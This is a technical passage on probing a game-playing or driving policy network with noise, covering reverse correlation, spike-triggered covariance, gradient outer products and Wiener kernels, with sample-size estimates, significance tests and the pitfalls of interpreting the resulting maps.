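The methods do differ in how many samples they need. In the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. For example, if the response is w · x, a single gradient gives all of w, but a single response is one number, which provides very little information about 28,224 weights. Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed after about 100 samples, but their networks were small,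 with 2 to 15 inputs. An experimenter who has the weights should normally use gradients for the logits and keep the average for policies that can only be queried through an interface, or for abrupt choices of action, where SmoothGrad would return a map of zeros.

SmoothGrad's usual settings need care when applied to a policy. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples and preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range, but they judged by eye which maps of photographs looked clearest. They often displayed absolute values, which would hide whether brightening a pixel pushes the agent left or right. They also point out that if the map is multiplied by the image, as in some methods, a pixel with value zero can never show up. On a mostly black game screen, that would erase most of the map.

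Noise pushes some pixels outside the range that real images can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these impossible samples and measures their share at up to 12.62%. The unclipped noise in the game agent's experiment also produces such samples, because half of the noisy values of a black pixel fall below the range.

### How many probes a map needs

Suppose a policy acts when w · x is greater than 1, where w has length 1 and every input is standard Gaussian noise. Then w · x is also standard Gaussian, and it exceeds 1 on 15.9% of probes. Its average on those probes is the height of the bell curve at 1 divided by the chance of exceeding 1, or 0.2420/0.1587 = 1.525. The triggering probes still average zero in every direction perpendicular to w, so the action-triggered average is 1.525w.

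That is the result after infinitely many probes. With m triggering probes, each of the other 28,223 directions contributes a random error of about 1/√m. Those errors are individually small, but together they have a length of √(28,223/m). A convenient measure of the damage is the cosine of the angle between the map and the true filter, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated patterns:

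cosine = 1.525 / √(1.525² + 28,223/m)

Setting the cosine to 0.9 gives m ≈ 52,000 triggering probes. Since 15.9% of probes trigger the action, the experiment needs 326,000 in all. A cosine of 0.5 would need about 25,000 probes, and 0.99 would need 3.8 million. Paninski's general formula uses the same quantities. For large samples, the error is proportional to the square root of one less than the number of inputs, and inversely proportional to the average of w · x over the triggering probes.

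People could not complete such an experiment. *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments* reports that a good classification image requires 5,000 to 10,000 trials, and describes even that as a serious limitation. Smaller inputs need far fewer probes. With the 1,764 patches from the design above, and noise of the same strength relative to the threshold, about 20,000 probes are enough to reach a cosine of 0.9. Borji and Lin found that their 784-pixel maps of a digit classifier began to look like digits after 10,000 probes.

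Rare actions require more probes in total. If the policy acted only when w · x exceeded 3, each probe that triggered the action would be more informative, and 11,000 of them would be enough. But only 0.135% of probes would trigger it, so the total would rise to 8.3 million.

The choice of calculation also matters. For the original policy, with its threshold at 1 and all 28,224 inputs, these are the costs of a cosine of 0.9:

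| What the experimenter averages | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Noise before the action only | 326,000 |
| Noise before the action, minus noise before all other actions | 274,000 |
| Noise weighted by the sum w · x itself, if the policy reveals it | 120,000 |

The subtraction helps because the probes that did not trigger the action also carry information about w. It reduces the number of probes needed by a fraction equal to the action's frequency, here 16%.

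Least squares can further reduce the number of probes needed. In any finite set of probes, some pixels happen to brighten together, and a plain average mixes their effects. Least squares corrects for these chance correlations. If the response were exactly linear, least squares would recover the filter perfectly from 28,225 probes. Deep networks are not exactly linear, but a network's logit difference may be nearly linear around one frame. Suppose a linear model of the 1,764 patches accounts for 90% of the variance in the logit difference. With 50,000 probes, the random error in a least-squares map would be about a third of the error in a plain average. Computing the least-squares map requires solving a system of 1,764 equations, which takes a modern computer very little time.

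### Telling a map from noise

This kind of experiment always produces a map, even for a policy that ignores its input and acts at random. The first safeguard is to compute a standard error for each pixel. If a pixel has no influence, its average over m triggering probes has a standard error of σ/√m, which is 0.0044 in the example with m = 52,000.

At a cosine of 0.9, how clearly each pixel stands out from the noise depends on how many pixels the filter covers. If the filter is spread evenly over 100 pixels, each has an average of 0.15, or 35 standard errors, and the map is clear. If it is spread evenly over all 28,224 pixels, each has an average of only 0.009, or 2.1 standard errors.

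The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too low here, because about 1,400 of the 28,224 pixels would pass it by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive at or below 5% raises the threshold to 4.78 standard errors for single pixels and 4.19 for the 1,764 patches. Searching the maps of all 200 base observations means testing 352,800 patches, which raises the threshold to 5.26.

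Shuffling the responses, as in the game agent's specification, is a more flexible way to set the threshold. Each shuffled map uses the same noise and the same number of left moves as the real one, but the moves are unrelated to the noise. The experimenter takes the largest absolute value from each of the 2,000 shuffled maps and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This automatically accounts for the number of pixels and remains valid when the noise is correlated or far from Gaussian. If each base observation's mean response has been subtracted first, responses must be shuffled only within the same base observation.

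Thresholds for single pixels miss diffuse filters. In the example with the evenly spread filter, fewer than 100 pixels would pass the Bonferroni threshold, although the map as a whole is a good one. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, propose a test of the whole map instead. They calculate its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and compare it with the lengths of 10,000 maps from simulated participants who answer at random. Consistent choices select similar noise patterns, which reinforce each other and make the map longer. Their score is

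infoVal = (observed length − median random length) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation of the random lengths)

and they treat it like a z-score, so that values above 1.96 count as evidence of a signal.

Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the published code departed from this formula by adding up absolute values instead of squares and leaving out the factor of 1.4826. When they reran one of the simulations with both versions, the correct version flagged 0.6% of purely random maps, while the published one flagged 4.1%. The correct version also detected the signal less often when three-quarters of the responses were random, in 30% of runs instead of 55%. Ranking the real map's length among the shuffled lengths avoids the scaling factor and gives the error rate directly.

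A statistically significant map can still be a very poor one. In the threshold example, about 510 triggering probes out of about 3,200 are enough to put the map's squared length five standard deviations above chance, but the map's cosine with the true filter is then only 0.2, and 96% of its squared length is noise. The test correctly detects that the policy responds to something, but the map is too noisy to interpret.

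The two half-maps from step 3 measure quality more directly. Their noise is independent, so only the real pattern makes them agree. If the cosine between the halves is h, the cosine between the full map and the one that infinitely many probes would give is approximately

√(2h / (1 + h))

If maps made from two halves of the data correlate at 0.68, this implies that the full map correlates at 0.9 with the map that unlimited data would give. For the map from 510 triggering probes, the halves would correlate at only 0.02. Comparing halves cannot reveal a systematic error, though. In the binary-noise example above, both halves would converge on the same wrong filter.

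Another check is to predict the policy's response to new probes. Chichilnisky says it is sometimes important to estimate the filter and the curve N from separate recordings, and with this many inputs it is essential. Each triggering probe is part of the average, so it resembles the average more than it should. With 52,000 triggering probes, this adds the equivalent of 0.36 to their apparent value of w · x, but nothing to that of the other probes. A curve drawn from the same data would therefore separate the two groups better than the policy does.

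None of these tests can show whether the policy has learned anything, because even a network with random weights responds consistently to its input and can pass them all.

### People reading maps

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed unstructured white noise to observers, who firmly believed they saw the letter S in it. In a second experiment, observers believed they saw a smile on a face. Reverse correlation of their answers produced images of what they had been looking for.

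Those images appeared because the observers compared the noise with an S in memory, and the average recovered the S. Similarly, if a policy's average over pure noise looks like a ball, the network probably responds more strongly to ball-like patterns, even though no probe contained a ball. But an experimenter who expects a ball may see one in a map that contains only noise.

Asking other people to judge the maps does not remove this problem. *Investigating overlap in findings produced by reverse correlation versus self report* describes a two-phase procedure that social psychologists commonly use. In the first phase, participants produce the images, for example by repeatedly choosing which of two noisy versions of the same face looks more like a member of some group. In the second phase, new participants rate the averaged images for qualities such as likability or threat. Brinkman and colleagues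 warn that raters may find information in images that contain none, and that their ratings depend on which other images they see. Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, found that the procedure produces too many false positives.

For example, suppose two groups of participants have identical mental images, and the experimenter averages one face for each group. The faces will still differ slightly because of leftover noise, and one may look friendlier by 0.2 points on a rating scale. If individual raters' difference scores have a standard deviation of 1, that difference is one standard error with 25 raters, which is not statistically significant, but four standard errors with 400. The additional raters help establish that these two pictures differ, but they add no evidence about the groups because there is still only one picture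 per group.

A researcher comparing two ways of training an agent can make the same mistake. Even if four hundred people agreed that one agent's map looks more like a ball than the other's, the difference could still be an accident of the probes or the two training runs. The researcher needs to train several agents separately with each method and treat the agent, not the rater, as the unit of analysis.

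A simple way to test a single map by eye is to hide it among 19 shuffled maps, all drawn to the same scale, and ask someone who has not seen it to pick the odd one out. A viewer who is guessing will choose correctly one time in 20. Such precautions are not yet routine even in psychology, where *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* notes that studies of the reliability and validity of reverse correlation images remain rare.

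## Finding features that an average misses

Suppose a driving policy brakes when the patch of road just ahead is much brighter or much darker than its surroundings, because the obstacle might be a white van or a black tyre. An experimenter adds Gaussian noise to a frame of empty road and averages the noise from the probes that triggered braking. Some of those probes brightened the patch and about as many darkened it, so the average there is close to zero. The map of these averages looks the same as it would for a policy that ignores the patch, however many probes the experimenter uses. SmoothGrad converges on the same quantity, so it misses the patch too.

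Whether the average misses the patch depends on the base observation. Suppose brightness is measured in standard deviations of the noise, and the policy brakes when the patch differs from the road by more than 2. If the frame already contains a slightly bright object, at +1, the noise triggers braking by adding more than 1 or subtracting more than 3. Nearly all the triggering probes therefore brighten the patch, and their average there is 1.48. Around a slightly dark object, at −1, the average is −1.48. The patch is visible in each map separately, but averaging the two maps cancels it out.

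Physiologists ran into the same problem in the visual cortex. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) explain in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* that complex cells respond equally to a pattern and its negative, so their spike-triggered average is flat. The standard model of a complex cell passes the image through two filters, squares both outputs and adds them.

### Comparing variances

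In the braking example the triggering probes have an ordinary mean at the patch but an unusual spread, because braking requires a value far from zero on one side or the other. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) looks for such differences in spread along every direction in the input. A direction is a pattern of weights over the pixels, like a filter w, and a probe's value along it is w · x. For a policy, the calculation goes as follows:

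1. Collect the m probes that triggered the action and compute their average, A.
2. Subtract A from each of these probes and compute their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every pixel and the covariance of every pair.
3. Subtract the covariance matrix of all the probes, C₀.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of the difference. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the amount by which the variance along it rises or falls when the policy acts.
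5. Shuffle the responses among the probes, repeat the calculation many times, and record the largest and smallest eigenvalue each time. If a real eigenvalue lies outside the range of 95% of the shuffled ones, keep its direction, remove that direction from the probes and test the rest again.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

ΔC = (1/(m − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − A)(xᵢ − A)ᵀ − C₀

where the sum runs over the triggering probes. Schwartz and colleagues recommend the repeated testing in step 5 because the range of chance eigenvalues depends on how many directions remain. They shift the whole spike train in time instead of shuffling it, which preserves the gaps between spikes. A policy without memory, tested on independent probes, needs only the shuffle.

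Suppose a policy acts when |x₁| exceeds 2 and ignores its other 1,763 inputs. If all 1,764 inputs are standard Gaussian noise, it acts on 4.6% of probes. The average of the triggering probes is zero, but their variance is 5.75 along x₁ and 1 along every other input. ΔC therefore has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 4.75, and its eigenvector lies along the x₁ axis.

That result assumes unlimited data. With 176,400 triggering probes, or 100 per input, chance alone spreads the variances along the irrelevant directions from about 0.81 to 1.21. A variance of 5.75 is far outside that range, but a direction with a true variance of 1.05 would be indistinguishable from chance. Schwartz and colleagues give 100 spikes per input dimension as a rule of thumb for cells in the visual cortex. For this policy, that takes 3.9 million probes, although an effect as strong as this one would be visible with far fewer.

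For a logit difference, the experimenter this time correlates the response with the product of each pair of pixels. This gives the matrix (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the experimenter takes its eigenvectors.

### Directions that suppress a response

Variance can also fall. Suppose a policy accelerates only when the patch ahead matches the road, meaning |x₁| is below 1. It accelerates on 68% of probes. The average of those probes is again zero, but their variance along x₁ drops to 0.29. Physiologists call such directions suppressive because a large value of either sign makes the response less likely.

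Rust and colleagues analysed 59 cells in the cortex of macaques and found suppressive filters in 41. In one complex cell, where the standard model predicts two filters, they found seven that excited the cell and seven that suppressed it. The excitatory filters all favoured one direction of motion, and most of the suppressive ones favoured the opposite direction. Across the cells with suppressive filters, the strongest suppression cut the response to the best stimulus by 63% on average.

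Rust and colleagues found so many unexpected filters that they needed a check that did not rely on the same statistics. They played individual filters back to some of the cells as films. The standard model predicted that one cell would respond only weakly to its sixth filter, but the cell responded strongly. The same check is easy to run on a policy. The experimenter adds an eigenvector to the base observation at increasing strength, with both signs, and plots the response.

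### A subspace is not a list of features

Suppose a policy has two separate detectors and brakes if either patch 1 or patch 2 has a brightness above 2. The average of the triggering probes is 1.17 at both patches, so it points along their sum. The covariance analysis gives the sum and the difference of the patches as eigenvectors. The variance falls to 0.53 along the sum and rises to 3.41 along the difference. A reader of these maps might conclude that the policy compares the two patches, but it only checks each one against the threshold.

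The analysis has correctly identified the subspace, the set of all weighted combinations of the two patches, and excluded every other pixel. But many pairs of directions span the same subspace, and eigenvectors must be perpendicular even if the policy's filters are not. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that adds up the outputs of four filters, each tuned to edges at a different angle. The cell's spike-triggered average was a round spot with a surround and had no preferred angle.

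The label "suppressive" is also unreliable. In the two-patch example, variance falls along the sum of the patches, yet raising that sum makes braking more likely. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a change in mean or variance is only a crude guide to whether a filter excites or suppresses. Plotting the response along each direction shows whether that direction excites or suppresses.

The number of significant directions is a lower limit on the number the policy uses, because some effects are too weak to detect and others change neither the mean nor the variance. For example, a response of x³ − 3x rises and falls steeply, but it is uncorrelated with x and x² when x is standard Gaussian noise.

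### Matrix size and false directions

The covariance matrix grows with the square of the input size. The game agent's 28,224 pixels give a matrix with 797 million entries, which takes about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, and computing all its eigenvectors is slow. Using the 1,764 patches instead gives 3.1 million entries, which is easy to handle. The specification's 50,000 probes per base observation are only about 28 per patch, so covariance analysis will detect only strong effects unless the experimenter adds probes or restricts the noise to part of the screen.

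Covariance analysis also depends more on the kind of noise than averaging does. Averaging requires spherically symmetric noise, but covariance analysis is only guaranteed to work with Gaussian noise. Binary noise, for example, can produce a false feature. Suppose two squares each take the value +1 or −1, and a policy acts when their sum exceeds 1. It acts only on the probe (1, 1), so the difference between the squares is always zero when it acts but varies across all probes. The analysis therefore identifies the difference as a suppressive direction, even though the policy depends only on the sum.

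Schwartz and colleagues produced this artefact in a simulated cell with two real suppressive filters. The analysis found those two with Gaussian noise, but found four with binary noise. Similar false filters appeared in experiments by Rust and colleagues, which used binary noise. Sorting the probes by their value along the average and equalizing the variance within each group before the analysis partly corrects the problem. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) extends the method to some other kinds of noise, but an experimenter who can feed numbers straight into a network has little reason not to use Gaussian noise.

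Even with Gaussian noise, spike-triggered covariance can miss a feature if the noise's pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in noise built from image patterns. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* simulated a model cell that responded to one known feature. The cell's spikes contained enough information to reveal the feature, but the standard eigenvalue test found nothing significant, even when repeated rank by rank.

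### Clusters and information

Sorting the triggering probes into groups can recover separate features from a subspace. In the two-patch example, nearly every triggering probe has either a bright patch 1 or a bright patch 2. Averaging each group gives about 2.37 at one patch and about zero at the other, which matches the two detectors. The original braking policy would yield a bright group and a dark one.

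In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for cells that add up the outputs of several smaller filters, called subunits. Their algorithm gives each triggering stimulus a share in every cluster, recalculates each subunit as a weighted average of those stimuli, and repeats. They chose the number of subunits by testing predictions on held-out data. For one type of ganglion cell in the macaque retina, the best number was usually four to six, and the subunits divided the cell's receptive field into compact regions.

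The subunits were larger and fewer than the cells that feed the ganglion cell, so each probably combined several of those cells. When Shah and colleagues used a finer noise stimulus, one subunit covered the whole receptive field and the rest were mostly noise, until they added a penalty that favoured compact subunits. The model also gives every subunit a positive weight, so it does not suit a policy in which one detector blocks another.

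Another remedy deals with ranking. Plain covariance analysis cannot tell an experimenter whether the average matters more than a given eigenvector, because one is a shift in mean and the other a change in variance. Pillow and Simoncelli, in *Dimensionality reduction in neural models*, put both on one scale by measuring how far the triggering stimuli differ from all stimuli. For a single direction, with input variance 1, their score is

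D = ½ (v − ln v + μ² − 1)

where μ is the mean of the triggering stimuli along that direction and v is their variance. The score is zero if neither has changed. In the two-patch example, the sum scores 1.46 and the difference 0.59, so the sum comes first. In a simulation of a realistic neuron, the best single filter on this scale lay between the average and the lowest-variance eigenvector, and preserved 10% more information about the spikes than either. The score uses only means and variances, so it still misses the x³ − 3x response. Maximally informative dimensions, a related method, can in principle detect any difference between the two sets of stimuli but needs much more data.

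### Using gradients instead

An experimenter who has the network's weights can avoid the cancellation directly. The gradient at a bright object points one way and the gradient at a dark object points the other, so their average is zero. Multiplying each gradient by itself before averaging removes the sign. The result is the average gradient outer product,

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(zⱼ)∇f(zⱼ)ᵀ

where f is the response and the zⱼ are the inputs at which the experimenter takes gradients. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) gives a plain reading of its entries. A diagonal entry is the average squared gradient for one input, which serves as a measure of its importance, and an off-diagonal entry measures how similar the gradients for two inputs are. A negative entry for two neighbouring pixels suggests that the policy responds to the contrast between them.

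The link to covariance analysis comes from applying Stein's identity twice. For white noise with variance σ², Hong and colleagues derive a result that for a policy becomes

ΔC = σ⁴ × (mean second derivative of the probability of acting) / P − AAᵀ

where P is the overall frequency of the action. The average thus measures mean slope, covariance analysis adds mean curvature, and M measures mean squared slope. Some simple responses to standard Gaussian noise show how they differ:

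| Response | Mean slope | Mean curvature | Mean squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁² | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁³ − 3x₁ | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 for both | +1 along the sum, −1 along the difference | 1 for both |

Squared slopes cannot cancel, so M picks up every input that affects a smooth response anywhere in the sampled region. But squaring also removes the sign, so the responses x₁² and −x₁² have the same M despite their opposite curvature. The last row of M also does not show that x₁ and x₂ act together.

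Gradients also reduce the number of samples needed when the policy depends on several filters. If it depends on five, every gradient is a weighted sum of those five, so five gradients at different inputs will usually span the same subspace as the filters. A deep network is unlikely to depend on exactly five filters, but a few hundred gradients may still show whether a small number of directions dominate.

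Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) brought M to wide attention in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They propose that each layer of a fully connected network learns to weight its inputs in proportion to M. On four face-classification tasks, M correlated at 0.97 or more with the matching product of first-layer weights. Their most useful result for explaining a network came from editing the input images. For a classifier that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, the largest diagonal entries of M were around the eyes. Replacing every face's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27. A control that replaced an equally large region elsewhere would strengthen the evidence that the classifier relies on the eyes.

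A single M for all inputs, like any fixed map, can miss a feature that moves. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) used the diagonal of M as a saliency map for small images that contained a four-pixel shape, and scored each map by its overlap with the shape. In one task where the shape stayed in place, the diagonal scored 0.34, against 0.05 for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When the shape moved and rotated, the diagonal fell to 0.08, near the 0.06 of a random map, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.54. A game with a moving ball resembles the second case, so M needs either alignment or separate maps, as the action-triggered average does.

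Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, adapt M to individual inputs by multiplying its square root by the input's difference from the average. For the braking policy, this would mark the patch as bright when the obstacle is bright and as dark when it is dark. They tested the method on networks that forecast sea temperatures from 2,162 inputs. For one extreme event, they kept only the part of the input that lay along the explanation and measured how much of the forecast remained. With their convolutional network, the new method scored 0.83 out of 1 and the plain gradient scored 0.20. Building the matrix took about three minutes, and they suggest low-rank approximations for larger inputs. The advantage may not extend to every kind of data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses M to filter gradients for tabular data, reports strong results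 on synthetic tasks but no consistently best method on real ones.

These tests concern classifiers and forecasts, and Borji and Lin left covariance analysis of networks to future work, but the mathematics also applies to a policy's logits. An experimenter who has the weights and wants to know which small changes to real frames would shift the logits can compute M from those frames without random probing. This is also possible without the weights if an interface returns exact probabilities, because slightly changing each of the 1,764 patches in turn gives one gradient from 1,765 queries.

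As with averaging, random probes are still needed when the interface returns only actions. They also help when the response is flat near the recorded frames. If the braking network's output is zero until the patch differs from the road by more than 2, every gradient on an empty road is zero, and so is M. Taking gradients at noisy copies of those frames solves this, because 4.6% of the copies cross the threshold.

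## Policies with memory: Wiener kernels and decisions that unfold over time

The game agent receives its last four frames together, so nothing older can affect its next move. A recurrent policy receives one frame at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, describe such policies with two rules, which in slightly different letters are

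m(t + 1) = f(m(t), o(t))

a(t) = π(o(t), m(t))

Here o is the observation, m is the memory and a is the action. The policy may draw its action at random from the probabilities it calculates. Each memory depends on the one before it, so a frame from the start of a game can in principle affect the action a thousand steps later.

An experimenter can probe a recurrent version of the game agent by adding fresh noise to every frame of a long recording and correlating the difference between the left and right logits after each frame with the noise in that frame and in earlier ones. This gives one average map for each delay. But a recurrent agent can also combine frames, for example by comparing where a spot is now with where it was earlier. Wiener's series, which proved hard to apply to the pupil reflex, describes such combinations.

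### The Volterra series and Wiener's version of it

A Taylor series approximates a curve by adding up multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. A Volterra series does the same for a system with memory, using past inputs and the products of past inputs. If x(t) is the noise added to one patch of the screen at step t, and y(t) is the response, then

y(t) = h₀ + Σ h₁(i) x(t − i) + ΣΣ h₂(i, j) x(t − i) x(t − j) + …

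The functions h₁, h₂ and so on are the Volterra kernels. The first-order kernel h₁(i) gives the effect of brightening the patch i frames ago. The second-order kernel h₂(i, j) gives the extra effect of brightening it both i and j frames ago.

According to *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System* (Miller, Vildavski and Norcia, 2008), the usable form of the series assumes that the output depends only on current and fairly recent inputs, that the system doesn't change with time, and that interactions among many inputs at once are negligible. A policy with frozen weights doesn't change with time, but its memory starts each game in a particular state, so the experimenter should discard the first stretch of every run.

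The Volterra kernels are awkward to measure one at a time because their terms overlap. Under Gaussian noise, for instance, x³ is strongly correlated with x, so a correlation with x picks up part of any cubic term. Wiener rearranged the series by subtracting from each term whatever the lower-order terms already account for. The second-order term becomes

ΣΣ k₂(i, j) x(t − i) x(t − j) − P Σ k₂(i, i)

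where P is now the power of the noise, which for white noise is its variance at each step. After this rearrangement, each kernel comes from its own correlation:

k₀ = E[y(t)]

k₁(i) = E[y(t) x(t − i)] / P

k₂(i, j) = E[(y(t) − k₀) x(t − i) x(t − j)] / (2P²)

Mano and Clark (2017), who calculate these kernels with graphics processors, use the same second-order formula with an extra factor for the time between samples. The 2 appears because the double sum counts each pair of frames twice.

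When a policy returns only actions, y is 1 for left and 0 otherwise. The first-order kernel is the action-triggered average at each delay, multiplied by the frequency of left and divided by P. The second-order kernel is based on the difference between the average product of two noise values before "left" and their average product overall. *Spike-triggered covariance*, by Samengo and Gollisch, makes the same connection for neurons, where the spike-triggered average corresponds to the first-order kernel and the covariance matrix yields the second-order one.

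A memory that keeps 80% of its value at each step and adds the new input follows m(t) = 0.8m(t − 1) + x(t). If the response is m, the first-order kernel is 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and all higher kernels are zero. If the response is m², the first-order kernel is zero and the second-order kernel at lags i and j is 0.8 to the power i + j.

With several patches, the second-order kernel can also reveal sensitivity to motion. Suppose patch A lies just to the left of patch B, and the agent goes left when a bright or dark spot moves from B to A, and right when it moves from A to B. A simple version of this response is

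y(t) = A(t) B(t − 1) − B(t) A(t − 1)

Its first-order kernel is zero for both patches at every delay. The second-order kernel is +0.5 for "A now, B one frame ago" and −0.5 for "B now, A one frame ago". Physiologists have used second-order kernels this way to study cells that respond to one direction of motion, both in cortex and in insects.

### The kernel depends on the noise

The formulas divide by the noise power, which might suggest that the result no longer depends on it. In general it does. The previous section used the response y = x³ − 3x as an example that both averaging and covariance analysis miss. That is true only at a noise power of 1. For Gaussian noise, E[x⁴] = 3P² and E[x²] = P, so the first-order Wiener kernel is

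k₁ = (3P² − 3P) / P = 3P − 3

| Noise power P | First-order Wiener kernel | Volterra linear term | Share of the response's variance that the first-order term explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7 | −3 | 99% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −3 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0% |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | 27% |

The Wiener kernel is the slope of the response averaged over the noise. The curve slopes downwards between −1 and 1 and steeply upwards outside that range. Weak noise mostly samples the downward part, while strong noise samples enough of the upward parts to reverse the kernel's sign. If x is the brightness of a patch and y is the lead of left over right, an experimenter using weak noise will report that brightening the patch sends the agent right, and one using strong noise that it sends the agent left. Both are correct for the noise they used, but the direction they report is not a fixed property of the policy.

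The complete series does not have this ambiguity. At any noise power, the third-order Wiener term is x³ − 3Px, and adding the first-order term, (3P − 3)x, gives back x³ − 3x exactly. The ambiguity comes from stopping at the first order, as every average map does. In the general relation given by Hong and colleagues, the first-order Wiener kernel equals the first-order Volterra kernel plus a contribution from the third-order kernel that grows with the noise power, plus contributions from higher odd orders.

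If only the first and third orders matter, the kernel changes linearly with the noise power P, so measuring it at two powers is enough to extrapolate to zero noise. Here the kernel is −1.5 at P = 0.5 and 0 at P = 1, which gives −3 at P = 0. Measuring at a third power tests whether the relationship is linear. Halving and doubling the noise's standard deviation, as in the game agent's specification, gives a quarter and four times the power, which is usually a wide enough range to reveal a change of sign.

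The shape of the noise matters as well as its power. Suppose the software clips noise on a black patch so that the patch can only brighten, and the response is the square of the difference between the patch's brightness and its average. Symmetric noise would give a first-order kernel of zero, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 before clipping gives 0.96, because clipping leaves a long tail on the bright side. Zabolotnii (2026), in *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input*, proves that, up to second order, the extra error from applying the Gaussian formulas to other noise depends on its skew and vanishes only if the noise is symmetric. For exponentially distributed noise, the expected squared error is 32 times that of an estimator designed for that noise. One solution is to rebuild the series from terms that are uncorrelated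 under the noise actually used, but with direct access to a network it is easier not to clip.

### Too many entries, long memories and sharp thresholds

If each frame is divided into 441 patches, as before, and the recurrent agent's memory spans 60 frames, its first-order kernel has 26,460 entries. Its second-order kernel has 350 million distinct entries, and its third-order kernel has about 3 trillion.

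If one pair of inputs among 350 million accounts for 0.01% of the variance in the response, about 410,000 steps are enough to detect the interaction, meaning that its entry exceeds a Bonferroni threshold for the whole kernel. Predicting the response from the full kernel is much harder because the small errors in all the entries add up. After 350 million steps, their combined effect on the prediction is still as large as the variation in the response.

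Computing time is also a constraint. Mano and Clark's code made the second-order calculation more than 100 times faster over a wide range of settings, which helps with significance tests, among other things. A recurrent policy's successive responses are correlated, so the test has to shift them in time, as with spike trains, instead of shuffling them. Mano and Clark estimate that 10,000 shifted kernels would take about ten days on an ordinary processor and a few hours on a graphics processor.

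An experimenter can also reduce the number of inputs by adding noise to game variables, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of to pixels. Five variables over 60 frames give 300 first-order kernel entries and 45,150 second-order ones. This method requires a simulator that can redraw the screen, and it covers only the variables the experimenter thought of.

Other remedies avoid estimating the entries separately. Least squares can fit a Volterra series because the series is linear in its coefficients, as Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021) point out in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*. But the plain powers of x are so strongly correlated that the calculation becomes unstable. In Zabolotnii's analysis, the condition number, which measures how much the equations can magnify small errors, exceeds a million by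 the fifth order.

Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, estimate the series without listing its coefficients. Their regression predicts the response to a new stretch of input z by comparing z with every recorded stretch xₙ. In its simplest form, the comparison is (1 + xₙ · z) raised to the power p. Multiplying this out produces every product of up to p inputs, so computing one number covers all the terms up to order p. Franz and Schölkopf report that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of inputs and does not depend on the order. In an example from the university HTWG Konstanz, a system passes 16-by-16 image patches through one filter and then a fifth-order nonlinearity. The fifth-order kernel has about 9.5 billion terms, yet the structure of the filter became recognizable after 2,500 data points.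 So few data points cannot determine billions of unrelated numbers, and a network that combines many features, rather than using one filter, may need far more data.

A policy with a long memory needs a different kind of compression. Engineers replace the separate delays with a few smooth, decaying curves called Laguerre functions, and estimate one weight for each curve. Five curves per patch would reduce the agent's second-order kernel from 350 million entries to 2.4 million. *Reservoir kernels and Volterra series* (2022) takes the idea of comparing whole histories and extends it to input sequences, using a recursion that updates the comparison at each step.

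These methods suit a memory that fades, but some memories last until something overwrites them. Suppose a policy stores whether a lamp last flashed bright or dark and ignores brightness changes smaller than 2. In a quiet game, one flash can determine the action for thousands of steps. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds the threshold on 4.6% of steps and overwrites the memory each time, so the first-order kernel halves about every 15 frames. With a standard deviation of 2, it halves in less than two frames. The kernel therefore shows how quickly the noise erases the memory. To measure how long the memory can last without noise, the experimenter has to flash the lamp once and then keep its brightness constant.

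A power series approximates a sharp threshold poorly. If a policy goes left whenever x is positive and right otherwise, the first-order term explains 64% of the variance in its choices. Adding the third order raises this to 74%, and the fifth to only 79%. Hong and colleagues make the same point about spikes, which are usually handled with a linear-nonlinear model. Recording a policy's logits instead of its choices often removes the threshold. When it doesn't, the first-order kernel can serve as the filter in a linear-nonlinear model.

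### When one action affects the next

Some recurrent agents receive their own previous action as an input. Suppose such an agent goes left whenever

x(t) + 0.5a(t − 1) > 0

where a(t − 1) is +1 if its last action was left and −1 if it was right. The only frame it reads is the current one. With standard Gaussian noise, the average of x before a left action is 0.70 in the current frame, 0.27 one frame earlier and 0.10 two frames earlier. The earlier frames do influence the action, but only by changing the previous actions. A reader of the map could easily conclude that the network stores old frames.

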